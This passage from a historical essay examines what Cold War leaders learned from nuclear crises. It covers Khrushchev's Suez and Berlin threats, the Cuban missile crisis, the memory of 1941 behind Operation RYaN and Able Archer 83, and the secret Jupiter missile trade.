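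Leaders often cannot tell which row they are in, because the details that would settle it may be secret or known only to the other side. They also have a motive to choose the flattering answer. The frightened leader Cohen describes believes he had some control over whether war broke out, so he can easily conclude afterward that he handled the crisis well.

The experiments do not refute Cohen, because their participants mostly read about near misses and had no reason to be afraid. Reading about a close call may reassure people, while living through one frightens them. But the two theories together can explain almost any outcome after the fact. With both, one can argue that Kargil did not make Musharraf cautious because he saw it as proof that he could manage a nuclear crisis, and that 2002 did because he saw how close he had come. Yet in 2002 he had threatened nuclear attack and India had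 not invaded, so he could just as easily have concluded that the threats had worked. Testing these explanations would require evidence, dating from before his policy changed, of how he saw each crisis.

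## What did Khrushchev learn from his nuclear threats over Suez?

Khrushchev is Cohen's leading example of a leader whom fear made cautious, but he spent the six years before the Cuban crisis threatening other governments with nuclear weapons. Historians often trace his boldness to Suez. On November 5, 1956, his government sent Britain and France notes that hinted at a rocket attack, and both countries stopped fighting the next day.

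Khrushchev had already made a nuclear threat before Suez. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study of Soviet archives, reports that in January 1956 he asked Iranian visitors whether they would like to "catch several hydrogen bombs," since their country had joined a British-led alliance. But he did not want a nuclear war. In 1954 he had read an article by Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb project, which predicted that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the countries at war. Khrushchev recalled that he couldn't sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons."

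He therefore learned from reading that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but not that threats were dangerous. He assumed that other sane leaders had reached the same conclusion and that his threats would never lead to war. Suez could at most add evidence that threats worked. That would still be learning under Levy's definition, which includes becoming more confident in an existing belief.

### The notes and the ceasefire

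On November 5 Soviet troops were crushing a revolution in Hungary, and British and French paratroopers were landing in Egypt. Khrushchev dictated letters to the governments involved, and the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, signed them. Slightly abridged texts appear in *Marshal Bulganin's Messages to President Eisenhower, Sir Anthony Eden, M. Mollet* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1956).

The letter to London asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states had attacked it, and said that some countries could do so without ships or aircraft, by "rocket techniques." It never said the Soviet Union would fire a rocket, but it ended by declaring that the Soviet government was "fully determined to crush the aggressors" by force. The letter to Paris put the same question with "modern and terrible means of destruction" in place of rockets. The French prime minister, Guy Mollet, understood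 the hint and complained in his reply about references to long-range weapons. The letter to Israel mentioned no weapons, but warned that Israel was endangering its own existence as a state. A fourth letter invited the United States to join the Soviet Union in using force to stop the war, a proposal the White House called "unthinkable."

To Moscow, the threat appeared to work within a day. According to *GREAT BRITAIN*, Time's profile of Eden, a secretary woke him at 1:30 a.m. with Bulganin's letter, and a worried Mollet telephoned minutes later. By that evening, Britain and France had agreed to stop fighting.

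But Eden also learned from the United Nations that night that Egypt and Israel had accepted a ceasefire. This removed Britain and France's official reason for fighting, which was to separate the two armies. Britain was also running short of money. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, the deciding factor for the cabinet on November 6 was a warning from Harold Macmillan, the finance minister, about a run on the pound. Washington would not help support the currency while the fighting continued. When Eden rang Mollet to say he could not go on, a French official recorded him complaining that his own party, the Church, the oilmen and the Commonwealth had all turned against him, but none of the complaints the site quotes is about Soviet rockets.

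Maloney (2026) reports in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* that Eden stressed the Soviet danger to Eisenhower after the ceasefire. But by then Eden badly needed to repair relations with Washington, and pointing to a common enemy was a good way to do it. Maloney also notes that CIA analysts estimated the new Soviet missile's range at about 800 nautical miles, too short to reach Britain or France from Soviet territory. Eisenhower worried more about the Soviet leaders' state of mind. He thought they were "scared and furious," and compared them with Hitler in his last days.

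Craig and Radchenko, like Maloney, conclude that the threat did not cause the retreat, but Khrushchev was sure it had. He often cited it as an achievement, and in 1959 he wrote to Nasser, whom he believed he had rescued, to complain that Nasser did not give him the credit. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Kremlin records, argue in *Khrushchev's Cold War* (2007) that he now thought he had found a way to weaken his adversaries "on the cheap."

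### Mistaking sequence for cause

Jervis argued that people credit a policy with whatever follows it, and Khrushchev's reading of Suez is a good example. How bad a mistake it was depends on what he knew. Suppose he began by thinking it equally likely that nuclear threats do or do not make Western governments retreat, and that if they do, the chance of a ceasefire by the next evening was 0.9. Someone who knew about the pound and the American pressure might have put the chance at 0.8 even if threats were useless. For that person, the ceasefire should raise the probability that threats work from 50 percent only to

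0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53 percent.

Someone who believed the United States secretly supported the invasion would have seen little reason for it to stop, and might have put the second figure at 0.1. The same ceasefire would then raise the probability to 90 percent.

On October 31 Khrushchev had publicly accused the United States of colluding with Britain and France. If he believed this, he drew a fairly sensible conclusion from a false belief. But the accusation may have been propaganda, and he could have found out that it was wrong. The White House statement rejecting joint action also called for an immediate ceasefire and the withdrawal of foreign forces from Egypt.

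He also overlooked that the United States, the strongest Western power, wanted the same outcome he did at Suez. That fact mattered most for his later plans, because in Berlin and Cuba he would be making demands of the United States itself.

### Was it a bluff?

Fursenko and Naftali call the Suez threat a bluff by a leader with no real military options. Maloney disputes this, citing aviation histories for the claim that three regiments of Tu-16 jet bombers in Ukraine were on alert with nuclear weapons, unknown to American intelligence. The bombers could have hit Britain and France even if Soviet missiles could not.

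Maloney also argues that the confrontation continued well after the ceasefire. On November 17 the Soviet Union exploded a 900-kiloton bomb, outside its usual testing season. Two or three days later more than 20 Soviet aircraft, probably long-range bombers, flew from Moscow toward the North Pole, and Soviet soldiers then began to hold up Western military trains in Berlin. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had raised the readiness of the Strategic Air Command on November 14. On November 29 the command launched Operation ROAD BLOCK, in which 72 B-47 bombers flew toward the Arctic and then turned back over Canada to make simulated bombing runs on American targets. The command returned to normal readiness on December 8. Maloney believes that each side was using its nuclear forces to signal to the other, and that the American display persuaded Khrushchev to back off.

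The flights and the dates add to the history of the crisis, but the evidence that the flights were signals is weaker. The Air Force asked for permission to fly ROAD BLOCK through Canadian airspace on November 8, before the Soviet test and the polar flight, so it cannot have planned the operation as an answer to either. Officials also said at the time that they did not want to give an impression of "greatly heightened" activity, which suggests that the purpose was not to impress Moscow. Only about half the bombers carried weapons, and the hydrogen bombs lacked the nuclear cores they needed to explode. The exercise was also useful as training, because crews rarely flew with a bomb on board. The Soviet test is doubtful as a signal too, because Khrushchev had told colleagues about it in October, before the letters.

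Soviet demonstrations stopped soon after the American message, and Maloney infers from this that Khrushchev understood it. Britain and France had meanwhile announced that they would withdraw from Egypt, and Eisenhower's intelligence bulletin of December 7 attributed the lower tension to this. Concluding that the bombers caused the calm because it came after them risks repeating Khrushchev's mistake about the rockets.

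A threat is a bluff if the person making it lacks the means to carry it out or doesn't intend to. Maloney gives good reason to doubt that Khrushchev lacked the means, but doesn't show that he intended to use them. Archival evidence that Khrushchev had ruled out nuclear war by early 1956 suggests he did not. If ROAD BLOCK was a warning, Khrushchev seems to have learned nothing from it. Maloney searched Khrushchev's memoirs and those of his son for any mention of it and found none.

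### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

In July 1958, after a coup in Iraq, Khrushchev again made threats to keep Western forces out. They did not invade, and according to Fursenko and Naftali he counted this as a second success. In August China began shelling Taiwan-held islands without consulting him, and in September he felt obliged to promise nuclear retaliation if the United States used nuclear weapons against China. This commitment to an ally alarmed him because it gave Mao some say in whether the Soviet Union went to war.

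Within weeks Khrushchev started a crisis of his own over West Berlin, deep inside communist East Germany, where the United States, Britain and France still kept troops. On November 27, 1958, the Soviet government demanded that the troops leave within six months. Khrushchev did not believe the Western powers would fight for the city, and put the chance of a general war over it at about 5 percent. A leader who took four such risks would face a nearly one in five chance of war.

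Suez helps to explain why Khrushchev expected the ultimatum to work, but other events had also encouraged him. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite on a rocket that could also carry a bomb to America, and Craig and Radchenko think this made him far more confident that the balance of power was moving his way. Suez also doesn't explain why he wanted to change the status of Berlin, whose Western garrison he regarded as a humiliation. And he backed down sooner than we would expect if Suez had fully convinced him that such threats worked. In January 1959 he sent his deputy, Anastas Mikoyan, to Washington to say that the demand was "not an ultimatum." In February he told Macmillan, by then prime minister, that the deadline had no particular significance.

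By 1961, pressure from East Germany was driving Khrushchev more than his own ambitions were. Skilled workers were leaving the country through West Berlin, and the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, wanted Khrushchev to stop them or pay for the damage to the economy. Khrushchev renewed the ultimatum when he met Kennedy in Vienna that June. He told an American envoy that he had promised a treaty with East Germany so often that dropping it would look like retreat. But in August he let the East Germans wall off West Berlin, which stopped the refugees without requiring Western troops to leave, and he never signed the treaty. If he had still trusted his threats, he would have kept making them until the troops left. Alliance pressure and the fear of losing face explain his conduct in 1961 much better than Suez does.

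Historians disagree about what Khrushchev wanted next. On January 8, 1962, he told his colleagues that the Soviet Union was so weak that it had to keep up the pressure everywhere, and he compared this to filling a wineglass until the liquid bulges above the rim. Fursenko and Naftali take this as a policy of confrontation that stopped just short of war. Craig and Radchenko, citing the same day's discussion, conclude that he was now content to leave Berlin alone, since the wall had made the city the West's problem instead of his.

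### Missiles for Cuba

Khrushchev's son Sergei explains the decision to put nuclear missiles in Cuba as a way to deter an American invasion, and he doesn't mention a habit of bluffing. In *How My Father and President Kennedy Saved The World* (American Heritage, 2002), he writes that after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, his father was convinced that a real invasion would follow. Cuba was 7,000 miles from the nearest Soviet port and the American navy was far stronger, so Khrushchev saw no way of honoring a defense treaty with Cuba and refused to sign one. But abandoning the island would have made other allies doubt him, much as abandoning West Berlin would have hurt the United States. Nuclear missiles seemed to be the only thing that would make Washington hesitate.

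A HistoryNet interview about *Khrushchev's Cold War* gives a more ambitious motive. Khrushchev planned to reveal the Cuban missiles in November 1962, once they were ready to fire, and to offer Kennedy a choice between war and a settlement covering Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing. He had told the West German ambassador to expect a crisis that month. The missiles would also have made up for a shortage at home, where he had about a tenth as many long-range missiles as the United States and could not keep them fueled.

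Sergei Khrushchev knew his father's thinking at first hand, but he was writing forty years later and wanted to defend him. Nikita Khrushchev said after the crisis that his main aim had been to save Cuba. By then, an American promise not to invade Cuba was his main gain from the crisis, so he had a strong reason to describe it as the goal. The conversation with the ambassador is better evidence because it took place before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

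If Khrushchev did plan a November ultimatum, he was repeating his method from Suez, a frightening announcement followed by demands. But words alone had seemed to be enough at Suez and had failed over Berlin, and a leader who still thought them sufficient would hardly have shipped missiles across the Atlantic in secret. Soviet weakness and the danger to Cuba explain the shipment better than Suez does, though Suez may help explain why he thought he could get away with it.

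A review published by the Hudson Institute blames Khrushchev's "unstable and mercurial personality" for the tension from Suez to Cuba. His temperament surely affected how he made threats, and he was making them before Suez. But it was much the same in 1959, when he abandoned an ultimatum, as in 1962, when he sent missiles to Cuba, so it cannot explain why he acted differently or why the threats largely stopped after October 1962.

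### What October 1962 taught him

The way Khrushchev's terms changed within a single day is some of the best evidence of his fear. According to his son, the draft of his letter to Kennedy on October 26 offered to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba and took its own missiles out of Turkey and Italy. Then an intelligence report arrived that an invasion was two days away. Khrushchev crossed out the demand about Turkey and Italy and spent the night on a couch in his office. In the morning he read that the invasion was off, was annoyed with himself for losing his nerve, and sent a second letter asking Kennedy to remove the missiles from Turkey after all. On October 28 he accepted Kennedy's terms over the radio, because he feared that war might begin before a slower message arrived.

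"This time we really were on the verge of war," he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, two days later (Wilson Center, *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU*, 1962). He said he had been "completely aghast" at a letter in which Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, urged him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. He warned that imperialism was not the paper tiger the Chinese liked to call it, and that it could "give you a nice bite in the backside."

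In the same conversation he declared, "I am of the opinion that we won." He argued that the Americans had promised not to invade Cuba and would never have made that promise without the missiles. He had made the same argument about Suez, that he threatened and the other side gave way. It was stronger in 1962 because Kennedy really was bargaining over the missiles. By that reasoning, he should have kept taking such risks.

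Both statements were useful to him. The danger of war excused a retreat that China and Cuba regarded as surrender, and the claim of victory made it look less like a defeat. His later actions are therefore better evidence of what he had learned. In January 1963 he dropped the question of a German treaty, and he issued no more ultimatums over Berlin. That August the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fursenko and Naftali believe that by the time his colleagues removed him in 1964, he had decided to replace pressure with patient diplomacy.

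Cohen's theory fits this change well, but fear was not the only possible cause. The wall had already made Berlin less urgent. According to the HistoryNet interview, Khrushchev had also thought Kennedy weak, but learned in October that Kennedy could control his generals and could be negotiated with. In Levy's terms, this is a diagnostic lesson about the opponent, while the lesson that nuclear threats can get out of hand is causal. The test ban is consistent with both lessons. Khrushchev had planned to demand it in November 1962, so his aims had changed less than his way of pursuing them.

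### The case for more missiles

The men who replaced Khrushchev drew a different conclusion from the same crisis. Fursenko and Naftali write that they sped up the Soviet arms buildup to prevent another humiliation like that of 1962. According to the HistoryNet interview, they concluded that it was dangerous to be without at least rough equality in nuclear weapons.

Whether they were right depends partly on why Khrushchev gave way. According to the interview, he feared a nuclear war because he expected the United States to win it, in which case more missiles would have strengthened his position. Craig and Radchenko hold that he thought nobody could win one. He told Novotný that even a surprise attack could no longer disable the other side and that millions would die in the Soviet Union too, which supports their view. He also said that the missiles in Cuba had little military importance because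 he could hit the United States from elsewhere, though this was partly a boast, since he had few long-range missiles.

Kennedy's behavior is also hard to reconcile with the successors' lesson. He had a large nuclear advantage, nine to one according to Sergei Khrushchev, and was still frightened enough to promise secretly to withdraw the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. If that advantage did not free him from fear, equality would probably not have freed Khrushchev either. More long-range missiles would not have kept the American navy from stopping Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. But with more such missiles, Khrushchev might not have been tempted to put any in Cuba, which is the best argument for the buildup that followed.

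## How did the surprise attacks of 1941 shape later fears?

The Soviet leaders who expanded their missile force after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 feared losing another confrontation, but they had feared a surprise attack for longer. Most of them had been young officials or soldiers in June 1941, when Germany invaded and found Stalin's government unprepared. The United States suffered its own surprise attack at Pearl Harbor less than six months later. Officials in both countries spent much of the Cold War trying to make sure they would not be surprised again.

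### Why Americans missed the warnings before Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, which worked mainly for the Air Force, explained the surprise at Pearl Harbor in her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. She divided the information available to officials into signals, which pointed to the attack, and noise, which pointed somewhere else or nowhere. Officials had plenty of signals but far more noise, and nobody could reliably tell them apart until after the attack. Her explanation was better than the assumption, held by many people, that only a blunder or a conspiracy could account for the surprise because American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941.

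In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. In hindsight this looks like a request for help with a bombing plan, but Japan was collecting reports on other ports too, and an American officer reading the message could take it for thoroughness. In late November, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war might be close. The Army commander thought mainly of sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators saw the Japanese planes coming, but an officer who was expecting American bombers from California told them not to worry.

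Most officials expected Japan to strike in Southeast Asia, so they readily believed messages that pointed there. Japan did strike there as well as at Pearl Harbor, and in hindsight it is hard to see how reasonable the officials were. Wohlstetter (1965) found in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor* that, only three years after the Cuban missile crisis, the atmosphere of the autumn of 1962 was almost as hard to recall as that of the weeks before the Japanese attack.

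She concluded that no amount of intelligence can guarantee a warning, and that a country needs plans that work without one. Unlike the lesson of Munich, this one applies to any kind of opponent.

American policy in the 1950s relied on warning of an attack but also prepared for one that came without it. The United States and Canada built a line of radar stations across the Arctic, completed in 1957, to detect Soviet bombers. The Strategic Air Command began keeping some bombers armed and ready on the ground, and by 1960 about a third of its bombers could take off within fifteen minutes. At RAND, Wohlstetter's husband, Albert, led a study of the Air Force's plan to fight from overseas bases. It found that a fairly small Soviet attack could destroy most of the bombers there before they took off. He recommended basing them in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling.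 In a 1959 article, "The Delicate Balance of Terror," he argued more generally that a nuclear force deters an attack only if enough of it would survive to strike back.

Officials often invoked Pearl Harbor to support measures against surprise attack, but the case for those measures did not depend on it. Albert Wohlstetter's argument rested on distances, flight times and the effects of bombs. Pearl Harbor probably helped most in getting the measures funded and adopted quickly, because few members of Congress needed persuading that a surprise attack could happen.

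Warning systems also produced false alarms. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland detected what looked like a large missile attack but was the rising moon. Officers doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York that day.

### What Stalin had ignored

Stalin's failure was different. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, reports that he had many detailed and timely warnings of the German invasion. But he assumed that Hitler would issue an ultimatum first and would not fight on two fronts at once. The Germans encouraged him in this by pretending that the troops massing in Poland were preparing to invade Britain and were there to stay out of reach of British bombers. When a spy ring in Germany gave him a week's notice, he wrote obscenities on the report. After the invasion, he blamed his intelligence services.

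Fischer writes that Soviet leaders seemed obsessed with 1941 for decades. Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, summed up Soviet military doctrine as "1941 shall not be repeated." One could conclude from 1941 that leaders must listen to unwelcome reports, or that spies must collect more of them. The record supports the first conclusion much better, since Stalin had plenty of reports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *ABLE ARCHER at 35* (2018) nevertheless describes Soviet intelligence as still traumatized in 1983 by its failure to anticipate the invasion. Fischer suggests that the services did not want to be blamed again for a leader's mistake.

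### Operation RYaN

In March and May 1981, Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told his officers in secret speeches that their chief task was to notice in time if the West was preparing a nuclear attack. He reasoned that an attacker would try to destroy as many vital targets as possible in one blow, so the side that better understood the other's preparations would gain an advantage long before any missile landed. The effort to detect an attack became known as RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack." The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, found the texts of the speeches in Ukrainian files and published them.

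It is less clear whether Andropov expected such an attack. In July 1981 he told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to win without fighting. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles, who doubts that there was a serious war scare, quotes this remark as evidence that Andropov trusted the Americans to understand the risks. The National Security Archive's version includes another sentence, "Maybe I am wrong." Andropov seems to have thought an attack was unlikely, but possible enough that he kept looking for signs of one.

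RYaN rested on the premise that even a secret decision to attack would require preparations that spies could see. In February 1983 the KGB sent its stations abroad a list of twenty tasks. Officers were to find out where government leaders would go in a war, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. They also had to watch for lights burning late in government offices and for the mass slaughter of cattle. Miles adds later signs, such as unusually full parking lots, officials leaving dinners abruptly and museums closing to move their collections to safety.

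Some of these tasks were sensible, since watching missile depots might have revealed an attack. Others showed how little headquarters knew about the West. For example, it asked the London station to monitor the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid.

Fischer finds a precedent for RYaN in 1941. Stalin distrusted secret reports because an enemy could plant them, and preferred indirect signs that would be hard to fake. His head of military intelligence proposed watching mutton prices, reasoning that the Germans would need sheepskin coats for a Russian winter and that slaughtering the sheep would flood the market with meat. Hitler expected to win by autumn and did not order the coats. The story comes from Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet defector whose larger account of 1941 most historians reject. On Fischer's reading, RYaN copied Stalin's preference for indirect signs, but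 the KGB set out to test the worst interpretation of the evidence, whereas Stalin had assumed the best.

### How the search could confirm the fear

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. They had much less reason to report that nothing was happening.

Suppose headquarters puts the chance of a coming attack at 1 percent and watches for ten signs. In any week, each sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing if an attack is coming and a 30 percent chance if it is not, so about three will appear in a peaceful week. If agents report only those three, and headquarters triples the odds for each one, the odds rise from 1:99 to 27:99, a probability of 21 percent. A second peaceful week with the same result raises the probability to 88 percent.

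The seven missing signs are also evidence. Each is seven times as likely to be missing in peacetime as before an attack (0.7 against 0.1), so together they divide the odds of an attack by 7⁷, or more than 800,000. A complete report from the first week would have lowered the probability to about one in three million. Real signs depend on one another, so neither figure should be taken literally. But if agents report only what looks suspicious, their reports can only raise the estimated probability of an attack.

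In a 1984 note, Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, worried about "getting deceived" by faulty signs and asked for constant assessment of whether events really amounted to a crisis. He later called the work a burdensome waste of time.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practiced releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe led to limited nuclear strikes and then to an all-out attack. In instructions that February, the KGB had warned that a real attack might come disguised as maneuvers. According to Gordievsky, on November 8 or 9 Moscow wrongly told its stations in Western Europe that American bases had gone on alert, and it suggested that the alert might be the start of a countdown to war.

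There is good evidence that Soviet forces reacted. Aircraft in East Germany and Poland went on alert with nuclear weapons. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his missiles went on combat alert and that he received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours. "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise," he said, though nobody could rule out an attack. On November 19 the defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in Pravda that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from "a real deployment of armed forces for aggression."

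An American officer may have kept the alert from growing. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), Leonard Perroots, an Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, advised his commander not to raise American readiness in response, because the Soviets were probably reacting to the exercise. Perroots later became convinced that war had been close. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reexamined the episode at his urging and concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put relations on "a hair trigger".

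Miles answers with documents from the Soviet Union's allies. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page about the exercise. Soviet officers were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize an order to fire. The Politburo, the top Soviet leadership body, discussed domestic matters at its next meeting. By contrast, it had held an emergency meeting on September 2, the day after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

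Miles also argues that RYaN could not have set off a panic, because it was still a research project to analyze intelligence by computer. RYaN's list of 292 signs was not final until 1986. Miles is right about the computer, but agents could send reports without it. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that some officers abroad were already reporting every two weeks.

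The timing of the alert is stronger evidence. Miles writes that it ended on November 9, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, when a commander who feared a disguised attack should have been most watchful. Slate reports instead that the Soviets unloaded their bombs only after the exercise was over, which, if correct, would greatly weaken Miles's argument.

Gaps in the other records are hard to interpret. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, was in the hospital, and the National Security Archive argues that he made his main decisions there instead of in the Politburo. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. Several Soviet officials said they had never heard of Able Archer, but some knew it only as part of Autumn Forge, a larger series of exercises. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge as one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.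 He also said he had felt no immediate threat of war.

The historian Vojtech Mastny, who also doubts that the exercise nearly caused a war, points out that the surviving East German files are biased. In 1989 the security service shredded many papers but kept those that made its agents look competent or peaceful. This bias is a reason for caution about Miles's calm reports, but it cannot account for the Czechoslovak ones.

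Much of the dispute is about what counts as a war scare. Fischer believes that Soviet fears in the early 1980s were real, but that Able Archer made more of an impression in the White House than in the Kremlin and was not comparable to the Cuban crisis. The National Security Archive objects to calling 1983 a "non crisis" but has found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. There is evidence that the Soviets had a general fear of surprise attack and that some of their forces were on unusual alert. There is little evidence that Soviet leaders mistook Able Archer for an attack, and none that they were about to strike first. An accident during the alert could still have been dangerous.

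### Pearl Harbor in reverse

In 1962, the memory of 1941 helped to hold the United States back. When President Kennedy's advisers in ExComm began discussing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, many favored bombing them without warning. On October 18, George Ball, one of the advisers, said that such an attack would be like Pearl Harbor, and that people expected that kind of conduct from the Soviet Union, not from the United States. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, pressed the same argument over the following days.

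In *Pearl Harbor in Reverse*, Tierney (2007) calls Ball's comparison with Pearl Harbor a moral analogy and concludes that it contributed to the president's decision to begin with a blockade. Ball reasoned that if a surprise attack was wrong when Japan carried it out, it would be wrong for the United States too. This argument required no prediction, whereas the analogies with Munich and Korea predict what an opponent will do or whether a policy will succeed.

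Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought the comparison to Pearl Harbor was false. Japan had attacked a fleet thousands of miles from its shores without warning, whereas the Soviet Union had secretly put missiles ninety miles from Florida after Kennedy had publicly warned against it. These differences are real and might justify using force, but they do less to justify using it without warning, which is what troubled Ball.

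Robert Kennedy was not consistent at first. In *Thirteen Days*, his memoir of the crisis, he wrote that he passed a note on the first day saying he now knew how Tojo, Japan's prime minister in 1941, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. But a tape of that day's discussions records him wondering whether the United States could stage an incident as an excuse to act. He may have found the analogy disturbing before he had made up his mind, or the memoir may make him sound more settled than he was. There is better evidence that the argument influenced Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, who had favored an air strike. Dillon later said that Robert Kennedy's appeal to American tradition had changed his mind and that he had not thought of the point himself, so he, at least, cannot have been using the argument to justify a position he already held.

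Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* attributes Kennedy's rejection of an air strike partly to practical difficulty and partly to morality. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile, and any that survived might be fired. Warning the Soviets first would have answered the moral objection, but it would also have let them hide the missiles or threaten to use them. Kennedy began with a blockade instead.

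Once Kennedy had made his announcement, a later air strike would no longer have come without warning, so the comparison with Pearl Harbor lost much of its force. The comparison therefore helps explain why he did not attack in the first week, but it explains much less about why he still held back on October 27, when his military advisers were urging an attack and he was seeking terms for a settlement.

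### The president and August 1914

The analogy with the First World War applied to the whole Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had taken from Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* the lesson that governments could stumble into a war none of them wanted, through misjudgment and military plans that were hard to stop. According to Robert Kennedy, he said he did not want anyone to write a similar book about him called *The Missiles of October*. This lesson was a reason to give Khrushchev time to think and to keep close control of American forces. On October 22, Kennedy had his commanders make sure that the crews of American missiles in Turkey and Italy would not fire without his order.

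Most of the evidence that Tuchman's book influenced Kennedy comes from his brother, who had reason to present him as thoughtful and restrained. A president who had never read the book would also have had good reason to fear losing control of a nuclear crisis. But Kennedy was born in 1917 and knew about 1914 only from reading and conversation, so if the book did make him more careful, that is evidence against Cohen's claim that leaders learn the danger only by expecting a nuclear war themselves.

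The lesson of 1914 also conflicts with the Soviet lesson of 1941. A government that fears another Barbarossa wants to react to the first sign of attack, while one that fears another 1914 worries that its reaction will look like preparation for war. In 1983 Perroots advised against matching the Soviet alert because of this second worry, though he may not have been thinking of 1914.

### Memory or vulnerability?

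Memory of the 1941 invasion alone cannot explain why RYaN began in 1981. Khrushchev and Brezhnev had also lived through it, but Anatoly Dobrynin, ambassador in Washington under five Soviet leaders, thought Andropov was probably the only one of them who believed an attack could come at any moment.

The military situation had changed. In 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships sailed into northern waters while evading Soviet detection. American aircraft flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. According to a history by the American codebreaking agency, these operations were "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." The United States was also preparing to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The KGB expected them to reach their targets in four to six minutes, whereas missiles from America allowed about 20 minutes to react. Washington said the Pershings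 could not reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists believed they could. Andropov was already gloomy before some of these events. Wolf remembered him describing nuclear war as a real threat in February 1980, before Reagan took office.

Fischer suggests that memory explains why elderly leaders took RYaN more seriously than the younger officers who carried it out. This fits Jervis's view of first-hand experience. But Wolf was sceptical even though he was 18 and living in Moscow when the Germans invaded. The younger officers and their leaders also worked in different places. Gordievsky could see for himself that London was not preparing for war, while the men in the Kremlin had seen little of the West. Familiarity with the West may explain as much of the difference as age does.

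More recent events could produce the same fears as the attacks of 1941. After American naval aircraft flew over a Soviet-held island in April 1983, Moscow punished some of the air defense officers responsible and put their forces on alert. That September, these forces mistook a Korean airliner for a spy plane and shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. The officers had just seen colleagues disciplined for letting an intruder escape, so they had reason to fear doing the same even if they did not have Barbarossa in mind.

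The United States had its own memory of a surprise attack, at Pearl Harbor, but launched no comparable search for signs of a Soviet one, perhaps because it had better warning systems and submarines that could survive an attack. This suggests that vulnerability mattered more than memory. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Soviet memory was much worse, since the war that began with Barbarossa killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens.

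The effect of 1941 is easier to see in how the KGB looked for signs of an attack than in why it feared one. New missiles and American probes gave Soviet leaders reason to want better warning, whatever their past, but no particular reason to assume the worst about every sign or to trust indicators such as cattle slaughter and blood bank activity over well-placed spies. Even these search methods have another possible explanation, because by the 1980s the KGB was struggling to recruit such spies and had to rely more on what its officers could see from the street.

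## What did hiding the missile trade do to the lessons of the Cuban crisis?

The Cuban Missile Crisis soon became a source of analogies itself, but for years most Americans who reasoned from it believed that Khrushchev had simply given in to American pressure. They did not know that President Kennedy had also promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, because he had made the promise on condition that the Soviet government never spoke of it.

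### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

On the evening of October 27, 1962, President Kennedy accepted the terms of Khrushchev's first letter, pledging not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles. His reply barely touched on the second letter, which Moscow had broadcast that morning and which also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He sent his brother Robert to deal with that demand in person.

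Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, reported the conversation the same night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy answered that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. Kennedy said the United States needed four or five months to remove the missiles within NATO's procedures but could say nothing publicly, because an announcement would tear the alliance apart.

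Robert Kennedy (1962), in *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, gave the secretary of state a different account three days later. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin "no deal of this kind could be made." But somebody crossed out by hand a sentence in the typed memorandum saying that he had mentioned four or five months.

The cable is the more believable of the two, partly because of what happened next. Khrushchev sent a private letter to confirm the arrangement in writing, and Robert Kennedy handed it back. According to Dobrynin's account, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), Kennedy explained that such a document could do "irreparable harm to my political career." He did not deny the promise, and Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) reports that he confirmed the "understanding"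 on Turkey, provided that nobody connected it with Cuba. The Jupiters were gone by the end of the following April.

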